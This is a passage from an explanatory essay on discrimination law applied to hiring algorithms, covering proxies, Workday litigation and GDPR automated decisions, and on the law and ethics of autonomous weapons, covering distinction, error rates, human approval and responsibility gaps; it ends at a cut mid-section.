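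Some errors don't fit this scheme. A face recognition system may fail more often on Black women because its developers trained it mostly on pictures of White men. The system applies no criterion that stands for race or sex, and it may not reflect anyone's prejudice. Kelly-Lyth thinks it is artificial to deny that these women lose out because of race and sex, but concedes that direct discrimination, as currently interpreted, doesn't seem to cover them. They would have to claim indirect discrimination, which the developer's customer could try to justify.

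### How close must a proxy be?

Few programs will have a rule about girls' schools that anyone can read. More often, the question is whether a combination of features stands in for a protected group so closely that using it amounts to direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues divide this question into *proxy capacity*, or how closely the feature is linked to the protected characteristic, and *proxy use*, or whether the program relied on the feature and treated someone worse as a result.

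For capacity, British judges require an "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though it needn't disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule passed this test because only men lost out, though not men over 65. PureGym's software, which sent every "Dr" to the men's changing room, appears to pass too, since only women doctors lost access to the right room. Ines's program fails because men with career gaps also lose points. If it had penalised only maternity leave, everyone it disadvantaged would have been a woman, and she would have had a strong claim of direct discrimination.

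Weerts and colleagues tested the idea on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One field gave each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the people listed as husbands, 19,715 were men and one was a woman; of the wives, 2,328 were women and three were men. An overall measure of how much the field revealed about sex was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because categories such as "unmarried" revealed much less. An auditor who looked only at that figure could have missed that "husband" and "wife" were nearly perfect proxies for sex.

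But correlation isn't enough. All 23 people in the records who were born in Laos fell into the same racial category, but the EU court has refused to presume that people from one country share an ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the protected characteristic must determine the proxy, just as being a man made Mr James wait until 65 for his pension.

An investigator can test whether a program used a proxy by changing the proxy and running the program again. If deleting the word "women's" from a CV raises its score, the program was using the word. The feature must also have significantly influenced the result. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. Her claim of direct sex discrimination failed because the break-up was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background.

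Weerts and colleagues point out that no court has spelled out their requirement of a deterministic link, and the EU court has sometimes accepted a looser one. It has held that an employer who bans only large, conspicuous signs of belief may be discriminating directly by religion, even though a person might wear a large sign for political reasons. Testing for a deterministic link also means imagining the person with a different sex or race, which raises Lily Hu's objection about what to hold constant. In a photograph, it's hard to say which pixels an investigator should change to do this.

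A strict test also allows a program's owner to justify relying on a feature shared by 97 women and three men, even though the program can do almost as much harm to women as one that relies on maternity leave. Machine learning tends to produce loose proxies like this, so many claims will remain claims of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues warn developers not to treat passing their test as proof that a system is lawful.

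### Intent in American law

The United States has a similar pair of claims, but intent matters more there. Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, sets the doctrines side by side:

| Claim | Must the claimant prove intent? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU, UK) | No, and implicit bias counts | Genuine occupational requirement |
| Disparate treatment (US) | Yes, unless the rule is explicit; lawyers dispute whether implicit bias counts | Bona fide occupational qualification |
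| Indirect discrimination (EU, UK) | No | Proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
| Disparate impact (US) | No | Business necessity |

In a disparate impact case, the claimant first identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

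Disparate impact is the natural claim against an algorithm because hardly anyone can prove what its designers intended, but the federal government has been abandoning it. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to make its enforcement a low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing guidance that has told employers since 1978 how to justify a selection test, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The EEOC planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

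None of this repeals the disparate impact claim, which Congress wrote into Title VII and an agency can't remove. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) adds that the government now treats the same statistics as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. But private claimants will have to do more of the enforcement, and the commission proposes to drop its requirement that employers keep selection data by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, a claimant may be unable to show that a program's results are unequal.

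### Can the software vendor be liable?

The most important private case is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. Workday argued that laws on employment discrimination don't apply to it because a software vendor isn't an employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate to it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.

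Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college. The lawyers accepted that employers who used the tool, unaware of what it does, could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Lin also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a task to a person from delegating it to software, and wrote that such a distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

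Vendor liability does not extend to every tool an employer uses to discriminate. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software has no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part in that choice, and Lin thought the timing of Mobley's rejections made this plausible.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under binding precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. So a US firm does not commit disparate treatment merely by carrying on after it sees that it is rejecting more women. The disparate impact claims went ahead.

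In May 2025 Lin allowed people over 40 to join an age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal. In June she let claims under California law proceed, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One claimant alleges that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave, so hers is a proxy claim much like Ines's.

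No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The 2024 ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true in order to decide whether they would amount to a legal claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse a class action that could include millions of applicants and to break up the age group (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

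In its new filings, Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the jobs one by one. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday adds that claimants were rejected or heard nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence, because most applications end that way anyway, and the features could still have changed how often. But if recruiters decided independently of the scores, the scores did not cause the rejections. Human decisions can then defeat the claim against the vendor, but this requires evidence of how recruiters decided, not just that they were involved.

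### Rules that do depend on a human

Unlike discrimination law, data protection law has a rule specifically for decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

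The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which the EU Court of Justice partly closed in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and said that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would have applied to neither company, because the bank could say that its employee had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had. Lin worried about a similar gap when Workday said that its customers do the hiring.

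Another judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. This right to an explanation may be more useful to victims of discrimination than the right to human intervention, because it could help them find a proxy for a protected characteristic.

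Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people and let them object and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, but sex and age don't count as sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

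The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a gig worker or close their account. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring.

Suppose Ines's firm adds a recruiter to avoid Article 22. If the recruiter clicks "approve" on all 200 results in a few minutes, this should not work, because European regulators' guidance doesn't count a token gesture as human involvement. So the firm gives the recruiter ten minutes for each application and the authority to overrule the program. She sees the score first, finds it reasonable and changes almost nothing. The firm can now plausibly say the decision is no longer solely automated, and Ines may lose her right to demand a human review. If the firm had bought its scores from another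 company, Ines could still try to rely on the SCHUFA judgment.

Her discrimination claim hardly changes. The firm still applies a practice that invites 60 men and 40 women, and it still has to justify the penalty for career gaps. Winning under Article 22 might not have helped her much, since the person who reviewed her application could have deducted the same points by hand.

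## Can an autonomous weapon tell a fighter from a civilian?

The cases so far concerned how a system treats groups. In the law of war, "discriminate" means to distinguish, and the first question about a weapon with no operator is whether it can tell the people it may attack from those it must spare.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that this definition includes systems navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that searches a street for armed men also fits, and most of the disagreement is about weapons like that.

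### What distinction requires

The basic rule is in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Warring parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States never joined the protocol, but this rule is also customary law, which binds every state. Applying it to a person can take four judgements:

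- *Status.* An attacker may target an enemy soldier at any time, even one who is asleep, but not a medic or a chaplain.
- *Conduct.* Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, for example by shooting or by delivering ammunition to the front line.
- *Surrender and wounds.* An attacker must spare soldiers who clearly show that they want to surrender, or who are too badly hurt to defend themselves, unless they keep fighting or try to escape. It isn't enough to spare those the attacker happened to notice, because the rule covers anyone the attacker should have recognised.
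- *Doubt.* If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

Taken literally, the last rule would prevent most attacks, since some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, interpret it as applying only when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. They would tolerate more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. The law gives no percentage, which makes the threshold hard to program.

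Distinction doesn't rule out all harm to civilians. An attack on a military target may lawfully kill civilians nearby if the attacker has taken feasible precautions and the expected deaths aren't excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this last condition proportionality.

### Equipment is easier to recognise than people

An enemy radar gives off a signal that a missile can follow, and a missile heading for a ship is hardly ever a civilian object. For targets like these, Wood argues, distinction mostly means recognising objects. Schmitt and Thurnher go further, arguing that even a weapon with no ability to distinguish can be lawful where there are no civilians, such as when it is used against tanks in a remote desert or from warships far from shipping routes. The weapon would have to stay inside that area, and arguably stop after a set time, because few places remain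 empty of civilians for long.

They compare autonomous weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a particular building. Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the desert, but firing them at cities was unlawful. On this view, whether an attack respects distinction depends on both the weapon and where it is used. This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal, but it doesn't help an army decide whether to send one into a town.

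Even equipment can be misleading. Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack a civilian construction vehicle. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, mentions children climbing on old tanks in playgrounds, and a warship so badly damaged that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. The ship is no longer a threat, but it may look the same on radar as it did before the damage.

People are harder to classify. Many fighters don't wear a uniform, so an attacker has to judge them by what they carry and do. Software must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and even someone carrying a rifle may not be a fighter, since, as Sparrow notes, men in many parts of the world carry guns as a matter of honour. Civilians can also join the fighting in ways that look like ordinary life, such as phoning in the position for a mortar strike. Wood proposes a program that treats everyone without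 a uniform as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of fighting, such as a person aiming a gun at soldiers. This would miss many lookouts and bomb-layers, so a commander who wanted to stop them would have a reason to let the program act on weaker evidence.

### Could a machine do as well as a soldier?

People often misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after flying close to look at them and deciding they were Iraqi. Schmitt and Thurnher use both cases to argue that having a human in the loop doesn't prevent such mistakes.

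The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually do better than soldiers. As Sparrow summarises Arkin's argument, a robot can take greater risks to be sure of its target, has better sensors, combines information faster, and doesn't act out of fear or anger. The legal scholar Heller (2023) adds that psychologists have found that people are poor at the kind of judgement the law requires, especially when they are in danger.

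In a 2025 reply to critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller says an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the army shows that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Heller thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

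#### Intentions

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, objects that identifying fighters without uniforms requires understanding people's intentions, and that machines can't understand people the way humans do. Heller replies that the law mostly concerns what people visibly do. A soldier who secretly wants to surrender is still a lawful target, and one who raises his hands must be spared even if the enemy suspects a trick.

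In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow makes the related objection that the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Some soldiers also pretend to surrender. Heller answers that the accepted signs are few, such as laying down arms or waving a white flag, and that fake surrenders have fooled human soldiers for centuries. A robot could wait longer before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation, but this is an advantage only if the people who set it up are willing to lose the robot.

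Heller seems right about surrender, since the law requires a clear sign. The wounded are a bigger problem because, as Sparrow points out, a badly hurt soldier who is alone may have had no chance to signal and may look just like one lying in ambush. Wood replies that the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably know, so a pilot has less of a duty to notice wounds than an infantryman clearing a trench. This is a fair account of the law, but it suggests that an army could reduce its duty to the wounded by sending a weapon that can't detect them. The duty to choose the least harmful weapon doesn't fully solve this problem, because it concerns harm to civilians.

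The best-known test case comes from Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. A frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The report argues that a soldier would understand her fear and the children's game, while a machine might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller thinks this is mainly about whether the guns look real, which software may judge as well as a person. If they do, the mother may shout something about toys, which software can interpret even in a language the soldier doesn't know. But Heller concedes that if she shouts nothing that settles it, a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing.

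That concession is narrow, but cases like it arise where armies fight among civilians, and those are the places where distinction matters most.

#### Weighing lives

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against a military objective, and that neither has a fixed value a programmer could enter. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that machines won't soon be able to judge military advantage well, but they argue that a commander can do the weighing beforehand. For example, the commander could decide that destroying a tank would justify one civilian death, then adjust that limit remotely if the situation changes. Adjusting it requires a working radio link, and armies are interested in autonomous drones partly because enemies jam those links. Commanders may therefore be unable to change the limit on the weapons where doing so matters most.

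#### Comparing the error rates

Much of this argument is about facts nobody has established. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) described systematic comparison of how well machines and soldiers comply with the law as "completely absent". The lawyer Marta Bo adds that there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target. Heller points to laboratory studies and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Shooting accuracy matters because a stray bullet can kill a civilian, but it doesn't show how often soldiers aim at the right person.

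The same caution applies to claims about drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that software guidance raised the hit rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. The drones therefore reach the target someone picked more often.

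Sparrow wrote about ten years ago that only human-level AI could make some of these judgements. Software has since become far better at interpreting scenes and speech, but an army doesn't have to install the best software. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that a program trained to recognise a single class of object can run on a cheap consumer computer and is enough for a drone to choose what to hit. Such a drone could not tell whether children were playing.

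#### Better than a bomb

Soldiers may also be the wrong comparison. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside. Its military value is so great that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb that would kill everyone in the building, or send in an autonomous drone that would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol.

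Wood concludes that choosing the bomb over the drone would be illegal, because the drone would kill fewer civilians. Many people would still feel that the drone is worse in one respect, since it picks out the civilians it shoots, while the bomb kills those who happen to be near the target. Wood disagrees, arguing that the drone is a machine and can't commit an act of its own, and that the person who launches the attack is aiming at the headquarters with either weapon.

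This is persuasive for a building that the attacker may lawfully destroy with everyone in it. It doesn't apply to a drone patrolling a market for fighters, because there is no headquarters to aim at and each person is a separate target. Wood also doesn't pursue the fact that the mistakes mainly harm the cleaners and secretaries, who might mostly be women or belong to one ethnic group.

### A worked example

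Suppose a system watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters. It flags 95% of the fighters and only 5% of the civilians. That is 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so 49 of the 68 people it flags, nearly three-quarters, are civilians.

The problem is that there are so many more civilians than fighters. The same system would do much better somewhere else:

| Place | Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
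|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Half-abandoned village | 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Front-line position | 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

*An invented system that flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians.*

In the town, a flagged person is still much more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and it is hard to see how a reasonable attacker could fire on the flag alone. Even if engineers cut the error rate for civilians to 1%, about a third of the flags would be wrong. A soldier with the same error rates would make as many mistakes as the machine, though probably more slowly.

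#### When one group gets most of the errors

Now suppose that half of the 980 civilians are men and half are women, and that the system wrongly flags 9% of the men and 1% of the women. That is about 44 men and 5 women, so the total is still 49 and the overall error rate is still 5%. An army that checked only the overall rate would see no difference between the two systems. But a civilian man is nine times as likely as a civilian woman to be flagged, and about 90% of the wrongly flagged civilians are men.

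The army might reply that fighters are usually men. If all 20 fighters in the town are men, being male is evidence of being a fighter, but it is very weak evidence, because 490 of the 510 men are civilians. A system that relied heavily on it would treat most of the town's men as suspects because a few of them fight. That fails the principle of distinction, since a civilian man has the same protection as a civilian woman. It also looks like wrongful discrimination on several philosophical accounts, since men could be killed because of their sex.

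Heller notes that most American drone killings have been "signature strikes", in which people, not autonomous weapons, chose targets by patterns of behaviour without knowing who they were. Heller quotes a description of the targets as "groups of men who bear certain signatures". Software trained on records of such strikes could learn to treat being male as part of the signature.

Other groups could be at risk for different reasons. A system would wrongly flag men from a community where carrying a gun is customary more often than their neighbours. A crutch or a white cane is about as easy to mistake for a rifle as an umbrella is, and software that recognises surrender by raised hands would miss the surrender of someone who can't raise them. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that sensors could use a person's size to recognise a possible child and make an attack less likely. This would protect many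 children, but it would also tend to protect small adults more than large ones, and so women more than men.

Campaigners have warned about such bias for years. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, cites growing concern about algorithmic bias as one reason to treat weapons aimed at people separately from those aimed at equipment. A joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before treaty talks in Geneva lists algorithmic bias and indiscriminate attacks as separate risks (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They belong apart because a system can become more biased without making more mistakes, as the example of the town shows.

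The usual explanation for the bias is the data. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic argue that developers build and test these systems on limited samples, some of them artificial or unsuitable. Bo cites research by Ingvild Bode showing that people can also introduce bias when they label examples, choose features and evaluate the results. Heller replies that soldiers also have racial biases, and that researchers have reduced bias in civilian AI, but hardly anyone knows how to reduce it in a frightened soldier. Another legal scholar, Jens David Ohlin, considers it an advantage of autonomous weapons that they would kill without a motive of racial or religious discrimination.

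Ohlin's point is true but limited, because the software in the example has no motive and still flags nine times as many civilian men as women. The arguments that real weapons are more or less biased than soldiers concern how bias could arise or be removed. To settle the question, someone would have to measure error rates for each group, as the National Physical Laboratory did for police face searches, and outsiders can't do that without an army's data.

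### What does a person's approval add?

One safeguard is to have someone confirm every target. Whether this helps depends largely on what that person can see. Suppose an officer reviews the 68 people flagged in the town and has separate information, perhaps from a colleague who has been watching the street. If the officer also approves 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians, the final list has 18 fighters and two or three civilians.

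Suppose instead that the officer sees only the image the software used. If a mop looked like a rifle to the software, it may well look like one to the officer, who also knows that the software has flagged it. An officer who approves all the fighters and nine in ten of the civilians leaves 19 fighters and 44 civilians on the list, so 70% of the approved targets are still civilians. The officer could even make the disparity worse by removing more of the women than the men because the women seem more harmless.

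The time a person has to check each target also matters. Schwarz and Renic describe American targeting software, developed under Project Maven, with which a person can authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They quote a description of the work as a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" At 80 targets an hour, the whole list from the town would take 51 minutes.

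The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is partly about what the person approving a target contributes. According to Hindustan Times' summary of reporting by +972 Magazine and the Guardian, Lavender and another system, The Gospel, generate and rank targets, which a human then approves. The Israeli military rejects this description, telling the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

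According to the published reports, these systems had a human in the loop. The disagreement is about how much the software had decided before a person reviewed its output. An officer who uses a database to find the original intelligence can check whether it supports the attack, but one who receives a name and a ranking has much less to check, and automation bias makes it tempting to accept the ranking.

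Heller calls the Israeli systems a significant cause for concern but thinks such software could also make officers more accurate. If its recommendations are good, an officer who distrusts them may do more harm than one who accepts them, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did by misreading correct data. Heller concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we can't trust the weapon. But an army has to know whether it can trust the weapon, and it can't infer this from a high approval rate, because officers might be approving good recommendations or failing to notice bad ones.

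### Strikes that nobody approved

In most AI-guided attacks in Ukraine, a person still chooses the target. An operator finds and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides when to use this technology. In a few reported cases, no person chose the final target.

HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* says that reports in 2023 described Ukrainian drones that found and hit vehicles without human help, but mentioned no deaths. The first reported deaths from autonomous drones in Ukraine came in a 2024 test. Citing New Scientist, HuffPost Greece says a Ukrainian unit sent ten small drones to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they used software to search for targets and attack them. The drones sent back no video. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the unit inferred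 that the autonomous ones had hit a truck and killed a couple of Russian soldiers. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents this as a claim by the manufacturer. A former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has given it some support. He told the New York Times that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

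The manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovsky, said anything the drones saw in the area would be killed. If the area contained no civilians, the test might meet Schmitt and Thurnher's condition for using a weapon that can't tell fighters from civilians. But they were discussing the danger to civilians. A soldier who had dropped his weapon and raised his hands would still have been entitled to protection, and no one was watching who could have spared him. The people interviewed said Ukraine's government forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovsky said the government was discussing whether to relax the rule.

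The clearest case of civilian deaths came on July 6, 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station about 14 kilometres from the front line. The drone had no radio link, and its software selected the final target, probably propane tanks. It instead hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. This account comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the investigators who examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the investigators found no antennas for remote control, and that code on an unencrypted computer listed the kinds of object the system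 could attack. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

Nobody approved the final target. The software was searching for propane tanks and may have recognised them correctly, but it then failed to get the drone past a building. It doesn't seem to have mistaken three civilians for soldiers. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Software trained to recognise propane tanks can't determine whether a station meets that test, or whether the likely deaths would be excessive. The people who launched the drone had to judge both before it took off, because they couldn't call it back.

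## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person?

The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone sent it towards a petrol station, and as far as anyone knows, nobody chose to kill the three civilians who died. The victims' families can still ask who is to blame, but some philosophers think that, with weapons like this, there may sometimes be nobody to blame.

People can usually be blamed for a harm only if they had some *control* over what happened and *knew*, or could have learned by taking reasonable care, what might result. It would be unfair to blame a driver who hits a pedestrian during a first, unforeseeable seizure, since the driver had no control. It would also be unfair to blame a nurse who harms a patient by injecting the wrong drug from a bottle the factory mislabelled, since the nurse did not know and could not reasonably have known.

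### Blame, liability and repair

Lauwaert and Oimann separate three meanings of "responsible" in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. Suppose a scientist carrying a tube of poison stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and the poison kills her colleagues. She is *causally* responsible. If she drops the tube because she wants them dead, she is also *morally* responsible, meaning others would be right to blame or punish her. Whatever happens, she has *role* responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

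Legal liability is separate from blame. A court can sometimes order a company to pay for damage that was nobody's fault, and people can deserve blame for things that no law forbids. Someone who did nothing wrong can also have a duty to explain what happened and repair what can be repaired. If a city's water main bursts and floods a house, the city should find out why and pay for the floor, even if none of its engineers was careless.

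The dispute about responsibility gaps is mainly about blame. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a gap, where even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame, from two more familiar problems. The first is finding the person to blame. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you will probably never find out who. The second is dividing blame among several people. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Autonomous weapons will cause plenty of both problems, in addition to any gaps.

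Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), sets aside what lawyers and philosophers call easy cases. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, or an operator uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is a tool for committing a crime, and that person is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human intended it or was careless.

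Responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia strike may be easy to assign. If the petrol station contributed nothing to military action, the people who decided to attack it chose an unlawful target. The drone's failure to get past a building affected who died, but it would not excuse that choice.

### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. In his view, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a machine will do when it changes its own behaviour as it learns, so neither is responsible for the results. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

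Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and drew the opposite conclusion, that armies must not use them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set out the argument step by step. With their premise about programmers and commanders split in two, it goes like this:

- *Someone must answer.* It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the deaths we cause.
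- *Not the programmer.* We can't justly hold the programmer responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
- *Not the commander.* We can't justly hold the commanding officer responsible for them either.
- *Not the machine.* We can't justly hold the weapon itself responsible.
- *Nobody else.* There are no other plausible candidates.

Skerker and colleagues state an argument that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills enemy soldiers, and that waging war with such weapons is wrong. Civilians killed by mistake have at least as strong a claim that someone should answer for their deaths.

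#### The programmer

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army took on that risk by using it. And if the weapon really makes its own choices, it will make some that its programmers could not have foreseen. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Comparing programmers to parents is too generous to programmers. Parents can't test a child in thousands of simulated situations before letting it go out alone. A programmer who could test a weapon this way and didn't is negligent, much like the careless designer of Ines's hiring program. Sparrow is right only about careful programmers, who are not to blame for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

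#### The commander

An officer who fires artillery knows that some shells go astray and is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow accepts this for ordinary weapons, including guided ones. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair Sparrow thinks it is to blame the officer for its choices, since the officer ordered an attack but did not choose the person killed.

#### The machine

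Lauwaert and Oimann argue that there is no point in holding something responsible if the reactions of others can't affect it. A weapon can't suffer from prison or disgrace. Being able to feel isn't enough to make something morally responsible, since a dog feels pain but we don't hold it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. They accept that moral practices could change if machines do, but they consider it absurd to blame today's machines.

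The difficulty for Sparrow is that the weapon must be independent enough to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not independent enough to bear any itself. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. Yet most people do blame the adult who gave the child a rifle. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them to fight, but not of the killings they carried out. The distinction between responsibility for using a weapon and responsibility for the killings it carries out matters for autonomous weapons too.

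### Which premise is wrong?

#### Commanders answer for the risks they take

One reply is that the commander is responsible after all, because people can deserve blame for a death without having foreseen that particular death. Someone who shuts his eyes and fires into a crowded train doesn't know whom he will hit. In the invented town where nearly three-quarters of the people flagged by a system were civilians, an officer who had seen the test results would know that most of the flags were wrong, though not which ones. If a weapon is as unpredictable as Matthias supposed, a commander can know that too, and sending it into a town anyway is reckless.

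This deals with reckless attacks but not with reasonable ones. Suppose tests show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the army uses it in an area it has good reason to think is empty, and the weapon kills a farmer who has come back for a cow. Nobody was careless, so nobody deserves blame. But a careful soldier might have made the same mistake, and we wouldn't blame the soldier either. The machine creates a new gap in responsibility only if it makes a mistake that no competent soldier would have made. For example, a soldier who shot children playing with obvious toys would deserve serious blame, but if well-tested software shot them, there might be nobody to blame.

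Criminal liability is narrower than blame, so an officer may deserve blame for a reckless attack and still be hard to convict. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can ever be enough. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

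#### States answer, whatever individuals knew

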